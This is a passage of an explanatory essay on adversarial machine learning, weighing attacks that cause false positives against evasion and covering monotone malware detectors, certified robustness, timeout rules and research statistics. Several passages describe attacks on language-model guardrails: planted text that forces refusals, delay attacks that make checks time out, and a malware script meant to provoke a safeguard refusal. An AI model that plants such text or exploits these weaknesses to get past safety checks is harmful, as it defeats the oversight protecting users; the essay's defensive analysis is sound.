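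How readily a model closes alarms also depends on how its training values the two mistakes. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 for closing a false alarm and 0 for sending it to an analyst. For a real attack, the main part of the reward was −1 for closing the alarm and 0.5 for sending it on. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, closing it earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

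1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

A model that followed this rule would close an alarm that had a 39% chance of being a real attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alarms for types of attack it had never encountered. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of these alarms, depending on the training run. Canale suggests that the reward explains the increase but could not test this directly.

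A safer design limits in advance which alarms the model may close. In three simulated runs of such a system, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output. The model hid none of the other 25, and it cut false positives from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further runs it hid four attacks, so the design reduces the risk but does not remove it.

### Turning the filter off

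If the filter blocks flagged mail and nobody reviews it, users who keep losing real mail may abandon the filter, as Barreno and colleagues foresaw. All 100 harmful messages would then reach the inbox instead of 5.

A spammer could therefore gain from an attack that makes a filter block legitimate mail, such as the poisoning of SpamBayes. The poisoned filter catches more spam, but once the firm switches it off, even undisguised spam gets through.

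People can also partly give up on a filter. An employee who searches the spam folder for a missing quotation may open a fake bank notice there. If the firm tells the filter to accept everything from the supplier's address, the filter will also accept spam from anyone who can forge that address. People may also respond to lost mail by raising the threshold for marking mail as spam, which lets more spam through.

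Barreno and colleagues measured the filter's verdicts but didn't study its users, so we can't tell from their work how much lost mail people will put up with.

### When a check runs out of time

A system that has to answer by a deadline needs a rule for inputs it hasn't finished checking. It can allow them (fail open) or block them (fail closed).

If a system fails open, an attacker can make a harmful input slow to examine, or send slow inputs first so that the harmful one times out in the queue. Either way, the system lets the harmful input through, which is a false negative. If the system fails closed, slow inputs cause false positives because it blocks the legitimate requests waiting behind them. Zhou and colleagues found that, under attack, agent guardrails with a time limit either allowed actions without review or blocked legitimate ones.

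The designer can use different rules for different inputs. Email can wait, so a mail filter could hold an unchecked message and try again later. The designer could let an AI agent keep reading web pages after a timeout but block it from making payments. The system could also switch to a quicker, simpler check, but then an attacker who can force timeouts only has to fool that check.

### Lowering the threshold

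False negatives can lead to false positives too, because a firm that has let in several fake bank notices will probably make its filter stricter. The simplest way to do that is to lower the threshold.

Lowering the detection threshold can work well against evasion. *Evading Classifiers by Morphing in the Dark* (2017) tested programs that automatically alter malicious PDF files until a detector passes them. The most successful program got every malicious file past a detector called PDFRATE at a threshold of 0.45, but only 68% at 0.40 and 35% at 0.35. Another program's success rate fell from 91% to as little as 5%.

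Those figures cover only the malicious files. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector also flags every harmless PDF that scores between 0.35 and 0.45, and how many there are depends on the files people send.

A lower threshold also makes it easier to cause false positives on purpose. In the earlier example, the supplier's quotation scored 1 against a threshold of 5, so the rival's "reference line" had to add 4 points. If the firm lowers its threshold to 3 to catch more disguised spam, 2 points are enough.

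### Detectors that ignore reassuring content

A monotone classifier defeats good-word attacks, because its score can never fall when someone adds content. If S is the set of features in an input, o is whatever the attacker adds and f is the score, then

f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(S)

Adding words to a message cannot lower its score in a linear filter if no word has a negative weight. Suppose a fake bank notice contains suspicious words worth 6 points, and the threshold for blocking is 5. In an ordinary filter, adding three good words worth −0.5 each lowers the score to 4.5, and the notice passes. If the filter gives good words a weight of zero instead, the notice still scores 6 and is blocked, however many good words the spammer adds.

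This protection makes the supplier's quotation easier to block. Suppose its score of 1 came from mildly suspicious words such as "payment" and "urgent", worth 4 points, and ordinary trade words worth −3. Without the negative weights, it scores 4. The filter still passes it, but the rival's line now has to add only 1 point to get it blocked, instead of 4.

Monotonicity also gives the rival a guarantee. The planted line is part of the finished message, so the message must score at least as high as the line alone:

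f(S ∪ o) ≥ f(o)

If a monotone filter would flag the line by itself, it must flag every message that contains the line. In an ordinary filter, enough legitimate content might outweigh the line. The attackers who wanted a language model's safeguard to refuse any request had to search for text that would make it do so, but attackers facing a monotone filter can use any line that it flags by itself.

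### What monotone detectors lose

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) measured the trade-off in *More Is Never Less*, using 224,965 Android apps from Google Play. They trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating each detector every month with 400 newly labeled apps. The attacker knew the detector and could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one.

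The table compares ordinary detectors with monotone versions. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%. The last two columns give the share of detected malware that the attacker could then get past the detector.

| Detector | F1, ordinary | F1, monotone | Evasion, ordinary | Evasion, monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5% | 23.6% | 100% | 0% |
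| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Neural network (DeepDrebin) | 37.5% | 13.1% | 100% | 0% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 38.4% | 96.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the definition, since the attacker could only add code. The defence reduced the F1 score by between 20% and 65%. F1 falls both when a detector misses more malware and when more of its flags are wrong, so these figures alone don't show which error grew.

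MalSets, the researchers' own design, loses the least. An ordinary neural network adds up all the features' contributions, so many harmless features can outweigh a few harmful ones. MalSets calculates a list of numbers for each feature and keeps only the largest value in each position across these lists. Added code can raise these maximums but never lower them, and the final step gives none of them a negative weight. MalSets also processes each feature's name as text, so it can use features that first appeared after training.

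Whether the loss is worthwhile depends on how many attackers adapt. In two further tests, attackers disguised every malicious app, and some of the disguised apps entered the monthly updates with correct labels. The ordinary version of MalSets fell to 36.7% in one test and to 30.3% in the other, where attackers also tried to keep their apps from being chosen for labeling. The monotone version stayed at 38.4% in both. The monotone version is about 10 points worse than the ordinary version if no attackers adapt and 2 to 8 points better if they all do.

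Herzog and colleagues also cite an earlier monotone detector, by Incer and colleagues, whose detection rate fell by about 13%. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), from Kaspersky Lab, applied the idea to a log of what a program does as it runs. Each new line can raise the probability that the program is malicious but never lower it. The model lost some accuracy on complete logs, but harmless behaviour after an attack could no longer clear a program. The same rule means that a harmless program stays flagged once the detector has wrongly flagged it.

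Some of this loss comes from the limited set of features the detector uses. If a harmless app has all of the features in that set that a malicious app has, a monotone detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so it cannot flag the malware without flagging the harmless app too. Herzog and colleagues say this problem affects 32% of malware if detectors use only 10,000 selected features, 14% if they use 100,000 and 3% if they use all of them.

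*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) supports this explanation with a theorem. It proves that any detector that is robust against a given set of attacks can be written as a monotone classifier, provided it processes the features suitably. So if an accurate and robust detector exists, a monotone one can match it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that such a detector exists for a particular problem, or that anyone can find the right features.

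A less demanding approach is to train for robustness only on malicious inputs. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) does this for insertions into malicious PDFs, without requiring every insertion into a harmless PDF to make it look more malicious. But the paper warns that protecting against larger changes can affect the false positive rate, because heavily altered malware may look much like a harmless file.

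Monotone detectors also fail to stop some forms of evasion. A spammer can still misspell a suspicious word, which removes a feature instead of adding one. Removing features is harder for a malware author, who has to keep the malicious code working. Herzog and colleagues note that monotonicity doesn't prevent poisoning.

### Guarantees for harmful inputs only

*Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* covers any small change, including removals, but only to inputs that the detector flags. For each flagged input, it calculates a certified radius, a distance within which no change can make the detector pass the input.

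The method uses a convex score, meaning one whose graph curves upwards and never falls below any of its tangents. Suppose the detector flags inputs with a score g(x) above 0. In the simplest version, the certified radius is

r(x) = g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖

The denominator is the steepness of the score at x. If the score is 6 and falls by at most 2 per unit of change along the tangent, the tangent reaches 0 after 3 units. The real score lies on or above the tangent, so no change smaller than 3 units can bring it to 0. The full formula also accounts for a step that first transforms the input.

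The calculation takes a few milliseconds, and the result is certain. In a test that represented malware files as images with one pixel per byte, a radius of 10 would mean that a file would still be detected after an attacker changed any 10 bytes. The researchers call this mostly illustrative, since reordering unrelated instructions can change far more bytes.

A harmless input has no such guarantee. A convex score can't fall faster than its tangent, but it can rise much faster, so a message that scores just below 0 might cross the threshold after a tiny change.

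A bad detector can also have large certified radii. The radii grow as the threshold falls, and a detector that flags everything has an infinite radius for every harmful input, even though it also flags every harmless one. The researchers therefore compared methods at thresholds where each detector was equally accurate on harmful and harmless inputs before any attack.

That makes the comparison fairer, but few mail filters could run at such a threshold, because harmful messages are usually so rare that false alarms would far outnumber the real ones. Equal accuracy before an attack also does not measure how easily someone could push harmless inputs over the threshold.

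A guarantee for one class can limit the guarantee for the other. Suppose a harmful message and a harmless one are 10 units apart, and the detector is guaranteed to flag every message within 7 units of the harmful one. It can then be guaranteed to pass every message within at most 3 units of the harmless one. If the two distances added up to more than 10, some message would fall within both, and the detector would have to both flag and pass it. A larger guarantee for harmful inputs can therefore mean a smaller one for nearby harmless inputs, unless the designer finds features that move the two further apart.

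### A test for both kinds of failure

A detector's resistance to evasion is only part of its security. A fuller test would have four parts:

1. Measure the clean error rates. Set the threshold on one collection of ordinary inputs, and measure the detection rate and false positive rate on a later one.
2. Measure detection under evasion. Keep the same threshold, let attackers disguise the harmful inputs, and count how many the detector still flags.
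3. Measure the false positive rate under attack. Let attackers alter harmless inputs or plant text in them, and count how many the detector flags.
4. Measure the worst-case cost per input. Search for inputs of normal size that take the most time or energy, and record what the system does if the check times out.

If the detector retrains on new inputs, the testers should repeat all four parts after attackers have had a chance to poison the training data.

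The first part needs later inputs because a threshold that works today may not work next month. Canale set a malware detector's threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the actual rates in two of the following months were 0.35% and 0.62%. Unfamiliar harmless software caused a much bigger change in another detector, MalConv, without any attack. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.09% of harmless programs built with tools represented in its training data, but 29.9% of those built with a tool that wasn't.

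Fixing the threshold before the second part prevents a detector from looking robust just because it flags almost everything. *EXE-Bench* (2026), a ranking of Windows malware detectors, uses a false positive rate of 1% for this purpose. It measures detection of altered malware, performance over time and computing needs, then combines the results into one score. This makes ranking easy, but detectors with the same score can fail in different ways.

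Sun and colleagues point out that the share of vulnerabilities still detected after every edit cannot rise as testers add more edits, so a good result covers only the attacks tested.

The third part needs attacks designed to cause false positives. The edits in Sun and colleagues' study added no false positives, but only because they were meant to make code look harmless. Someone who wanted a rival's code rejected would use different edits. Kozák and Jureček offer a better model, since they adapted the same tools to cause both false negatives and false positives and ran them on the same detectors. Zhang and colleagues call resistance to induced false positives a new dimension in the evaluation of language-model safeguards. Their tests of defences show why evaluations should cover both kinds of error, because the defences that weakened their attack also made the guardrails miss most harmful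 prompts.

The table below gives invented results for two mail filters that do equally well in the first two parts.

| Measure | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate without an attack | 95% | 95% |
| False positive rate without an attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Detection rate under evasion | 80% | 80% |
| Harmless messages flagged if they contain planted text | 2% | 60% |
| Time for an ordinary message | 0.05 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
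| Time for the slowest message found | 0.2 seconds | 40 seconds |

Suppose each filter receives a million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, and the firm again reviews 1,200 alarms a day in random order. Attackers disguise all the harmful messages and plant text in 10,000 harmless ones. Filter A raises about 1,270 alarms, and the staff find about 76 of the 80 harmful messages it detects. Filter B raises about 7,070 alarms, and the staff find about 14 harmful messages.

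An attacker could also replace 1,000 of the million messages with the slowest kind. Filter A would then need about 14 hours of computing a day, hardly more than usual. Filter B would need about 25 hours, so a single machine would fall further behind every day.

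## Why research has concentrated on evasion

Researchers seem to have mostly studied how attackers get harmful inputs past classifiers. Even the tools that Kozák and Jureček used to get harmless programs flagged were first built to disguise malware. Counts of published papers only partly support this impression.

### What the counts show

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues sorted the published attacks they discussed by stage and security violation. The table below gives the number of different works in each class, with targeted and indiscriminate attacks counted together. Some works appear in two classes.

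| Stage of the attack | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 5 | 1 |

The table's only work on availability at deployment is a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which don't require the target to be a learning system. At the training stage, works on availability outnumber those on integrity and include the allergy attack on Autograph and the Berkeley group's own attack on SpamBayes. Early researchers therefore did study availability, but they overlooked attempts to make a finished classifier block harmless inputs. The table covers only ten works, though, which were chosen as examples.

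In a larger count, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. The next table groups these papers by main attack, using the review's list. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and model stealing means copying a model.

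| Main attack | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | 13 | 13 | 20 | 46 |
| Poisoning | 4 | 3 | 11 | 18 |
| Membership inference | 4 | 5 | 7 | 16 |
| Model stealing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |

Evasion accounts for 52% of the papers in the review and is the largest group every year, though its share fell from 57% to 49%. The review has no category for availability and does not separate evasion that causes false negatives from evasion that causes false positives, so the 52% does not measure how much research is about false negatives.

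In one of the 46 evasion papers, Nassi and colleagues made real self-driving cars stop by showing them "phantom" human figures that had no depth. Stopping for a person who isn't there is closer to a false positive, and the likely victims are the car's passengers and people in the traffic behind.

Many of the other papers study errors that are neither false negatives nor false positives. In 63% of the 88 papers, the experiments used images, and image classifiers often have many classes. A wrong label from such a classifier, such as a speed limit for a stop sign, does not mean that a harmful input has passed as harmless. Detectors are a small part of this research. Apruzzese and colleagues say that only 5% of the papers consider malware, phishing or intrusion detection, though their own list has seven papers with malware or phishing data (8%) and five more with network data.

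The review also leaves out federated learning, on the grounds that its problems belong mostly to distributed computing. Much of the research on poisoning that ruins a model's accuracy is about federated learning, so the review probably understates the interest in availability attacks.

### Getting through pays

An attacker who gets past a detector often gains immediately. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe fraudsters who obtained $77 million by using stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past the facial recognition that a Chinese tax office relied on to validate invoices. A supplier who gets a detector to block a rival's quotation to a building firm earns nothing unless the firm then buys from that supplier.

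Cases like this one are good evidence that attackers profit from false negatives, but criminals also profit from denying service. Raff and colleagues themselves note that attacks on hospitals are mostly ransomware, which makes money by locking the victim's computers until somebody pays. The direct gain from evading detection therefore explains why people study evasion, but not why they would neglect induced false positives.

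### Attackers write their own inputs

Research may also have concentrated on evasion because attackers control their own inputs but not other people's. *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation for network intrusion detectors. It concludes that the most realistic attacker inside a company's network alters the traffic of computers already under the attacker's control and guesses some of the features that the detector uses. This attacker has no access to the training data and never sees the detector's verdicts.

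The conclusion rests on expert judgement about how companies protect their systems rather than a count of attacks. It is a good reason to study evasion before poisoning, but a weaker reason to study false negatives before false positives, because attackers can send decoys like those of Stick and Snot without controlling anyone else's traffic.

The study excludes such decoys by assuming that the attacker already has a foothold in the network and wants to remain undetected. Such an attacker has strong reason to avoid alarms. The study also defines evasion in this setting as getting malicious samples classified as legitimate.

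### Assumptions in the problem statement

Other researchers also assume, more broadly, that attackers want to evade detection. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* rules out the possibility that attackers want to cause false positives in spam filtering. Biggio and colleagues describe an arms race in which attackers typically alter their samples to escape detection, while the designer tries to catch them without raising too many false alarms. In this description, false positives are a side effect of the defence. They add, however, that an attacker may more generally want to make the learner ineffective.

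Terminology reinforces the focus on evasion. According to the review of 88 papers, machine-learning researchers use "evasion" for any misclassification that an attacker causes at deployment, while security specialists use it only for getting something malicious past a detector. Security specialists have no common name for an induced false positive, which machine-learning researchers would call evasion.

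These assumptions are easy to document, but it is harder to show that they influence what researchers study. Authors could instead be making these assumptions because the field already studies that kind of attacker.

### Cheaper ways to deny service

Barreno and colleagues suspected that service could be denied more easily by other means than by fooling a trained classifier, but they did not compare the effort required. In 2014, Biggio and colleagues wrote that availability attacks at deployment were possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". They did not say who held this view or why.

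The suspicion is plausible, because an attacker who wanted to keep a shop's customers out in 2010 could flood its website with traffic without knowing anything about its intrusion detector.

But easier methods exist for evasion too, and researchers studied it anyway. Raff and colleagues point out that malware authors can get past antivirus programs with ready-made "packing" tools, which scramble a file's contents, so they don't need an optimised disguise. They also argue that someone with enough access to alter a medical scan undetected, so that a model misses a cancer, could more easily change the patient's record.

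Attackers may pass over an attack because an easier one is available, but this can't by itself explain which attacks researchers study. Much of the literature on evasion covers attacks that have easier substitutes.

### An easy experiment

Evasion of an image classifier makes a convenient experiment. The researcher takes an image x with the correct label y, chooses a limit ε and looks for an altered image x′ such that

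‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

The first condition keeps the change small, for example by limiting how much any pixel may change. The second is that the classifier f gets the altered image wrong. Anyone with a public image collection can run this test and report the share of images for which the attack succeeds. The test requires no real attacker or victim, and no decision about which mistakes do harm.

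The review's figures fit this explanation. About 80% of the papers tested models that the researchers had built themselves or trained on standard datasets, and 89% covered only neural networks. More than three quarters of the 2019 papers used images, typically from well-known collections such as MNIST and CIFAR, though the share fell to half in 2021.

Research on intrusion detectors shows similar shortcuts. At least a dozen of the published attacks that Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues tabulated use the same dataset, KDD99. Most of the attacks change the numbers that the detector receives, not real network traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues consider that kind of attack among the least realistic, because the attacker would have to break into the part of the detector that computes those numbers.

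Convenience helps explain why so many researchers study attacks at deployment, but not why they prefer false negatives. The formula allows any wrong label, and a researcher with a malware detector could start from a harmless file just as easily as from a malicious one. The imbalance in the 2010 table also predates the boom in image research, which, according to the review, began when Szegedy and colleagues showed that small changes could fool deep neural networks. Benchmarks therefore can't have started the concentration on evasion, though they may have strengthened it.

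### What real attackers do

If research focuses on evasion because of real threats, attackers should be using the methods that researchers study. In August 2022, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for such attacks in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

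They then examined the logs of a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to collect passwords. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and its results were uncertain for 9,174 that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers reviewed 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the detector.

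The attackers had used simple tricks. They had changed the style of the company's name in 25 cases, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. Some had removed the logo or the name. The researchers thought it unlikely that anyone had calculated gradients to make these pages, but acknowledged they couldn't prove it.

So real attackers do evade detectors, but apparently without the methods most common in the literature. All 100 pages in the study's sample were phishing pages, so it could not have included a harmless page that someone had altered to get it blocked. The sample was also limited to pages that the detector classified with low confidence, which excludes any phishing page disguised well enough for the detector to classify it as harmless with high confidence.

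The incident search has a similar weakness. A supplier whose quotations keep disappearing would probably report a fault in the mail system, if anything, and would not call the problem "adversarial machine learning".

Attacks on large services are also harder than those in most experiments. Facebook's anti-spam system has four layers, which check for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and forbidden content. Researchers usually attack models like those in the last layer. A spammer has to get past all four, and typically can't tell which one blocked a post. Getting a harmless post removed may be easier, because a mistake by one layer could be enough. This follows from the way the layers combine, but Apruzzese and colleagues did not test it.

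### What practitioners worry about

Surveys suggest that most companies give attacks on machine learning a low priority. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 companies. According to the review, most didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and the companies' main worry was poisoning. Raff and colleagues report that only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models. Later surveys found much the same. In 2022, Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about defences, and the general response was "Why do so?"

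Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in a public discussion that year that many common attacks already got past detection, so he saw no reason to put this one first. He added that computing a disguise costs criminals less than building a tool that produces many different attacks that share no obvious feature.

Berlin's argument concerns which of the attacks that get through should take priority, so it doesn't support a shift towards false positives. It does undermine the claim that researchers concentrate on evasion because the industry asked for it, because poisoning would have come first if the surveys had guided research. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that the 2020 survey did cause some of the rise in poisoning papers in 2021, though their only evidence is the timing.

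### Whether a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues go further and argue that most companies have no immediate need for models that resist attack. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which is less accurate on ordinary inputs. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy without attacks, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model does no worse on attacks than on anything else. The two error rates are then

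ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is worthwhile only when z is less than pA. With an accuracy (A) of 95% and one attack in every 100 inputs (p = 0.01), this means it is worthwhile only if it loses less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

Attacks often do more harm than ordinary errors, and this changes the answer. With the same figures, giving up five points of accuracy is worthwhile if a successful attack does at least 5.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error. This calculation leaves out training, which Raff and colleagues say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model.

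The formula weights ordinary false positives and false negatives equally and assumes that the robust model stops every kind of attack, but many defences stop only one kind. Suppose half the attacks are disguised harmful inputs and half are harmless inputs that someone has altered to get them blocked. If the robust model resists only the first half, the largest loss of accuracy that its robustness can offset falls from 0.95 points to about 0.48. Counting induced false positives therefore strengthens the argument against giving up accuracy for a model that resists only evasion.

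Raff and colleagues also rate attacks by how realistic they are for an average company. They rate evasion by an attacker with little or no inside knowledge as realistic, and poisoning as unrealistic or impractical. They acknowledge that these ratings are partly a matter of judgement. They seem too confident about poisoning in the case of a spam filter that learns from incoming mail, since the attacker in the SpamBayes study only needed to be able to send messages.

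To support their case, they review eight incidents and well-known demonstrations, mostly from a public catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE. They find that in most of them, a measure outside the model, such as fingerprint checks or registered devices, would have been enough. None of the eight is an attempt to get harmless inputs blocked. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but a small selection of known attacks can't show how often people attempt unknown ones.

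They do recommend robust models for governments and banks, which face determined attackers, and for companies that supply models to others, which can expose all their customers at once. They also recommend them for products that attackers can buy and take apart. The antivirus product Cylance used a list of trusted software to avoid false positives. Researchers extracted the list and inserted text from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as safe.

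Raff and colleagues also defend research on attacks that nobody has carried out, because it reveals what models really learn. By that argument, the focus on evasion can be worthwhile even if it doesn't match what criminals do. The same argument would apply to research on induced false positives, which can also show that a guardrail reacts to a meaningless fragment.

### Automatic blocking and other people's text

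Zhang and colleagues showed that attacks that induce false positives can work, and they think developers have overlooked them. Whether these attacks deserve more attention depends largely on whether attackers still have easier ways to deny service. Two changes in how people use classifiers have weakened the objection that easier ways exist.

Automatic blocking makes even a single false positive harmful to a user. It can also help an attacker improve the attack. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues note that intruders normally can't see a network detector's verdicts, because the alarms go to the administrators. If the system blocks flagged traffic, an intruder may be able to work out the verdict by checking whether the traffic arrives.

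The other change is that language-model systems process text written by strangers. Text planted by an attacker can keep causing refusals or slowing safety checks without further effort, whereas a flood of traffic does harm only while the attacker keeps sending it.

Planted text also gets around some of the protections that Raff and colleagues recommend in place of robust models. For example, they suggest making users register with a credit card so that attacking the model is more trouble than it is worth. Registration deters people who send their own malicious requests, but it doesn't stop an attack planted in a web page, because the request comes from a legitimate user who has already registered.

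The older argument still holds where neither change applies, because the building firm's rival can fill the firm's inbox with junk without knowing how the filter works.

Better data would help show how much attention each attack deserves. Raff and colleagues advise companies to check a random sample of their models' decisions by hand, which puts an upper limit on how common attacks can be. For induced false positives, the sample should come from the blocked inputs, because they are such a small share of all inputs that a general sample would include few of them. If reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen blocked messages and found no planted text, the company could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its blocked messages contained any. This assumes that the reviewers can recognise planted text, which is difficult when it looks like an ordinary polite instruction.

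### Signs of a shift

Several works from 2025 and 2026 study the neglected attacks. Zhang and colleagues tried to cause refusals, and Kozák and Jureček measured false negatives and false positives with the same tools. *OverThink* and the guardrail study by Zhou and colleagues examined attacks that cause delay. By 2026 there were enough delay attacks for Gu and colleagues to survey them.

These examples show that researchers have taken up the subject, but not that its share of all research has grown. Work on evasion also continues, including the 2026 studies by Sun and colleagues and by Herzog and colleagues. The review of 88 papers stops at 2021, before most of the language-model systems in these newer studies existed, and a paper on slowing a model down would not clearly fit any of its four categories.

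Most of the new work is about language models, whose safeguards can refuse a request without any human decision. Attackers have started to experiment with those refusals too, though not always to deny service. The script that ESET described was apparently meant to cause a refusal so that malware would get through.
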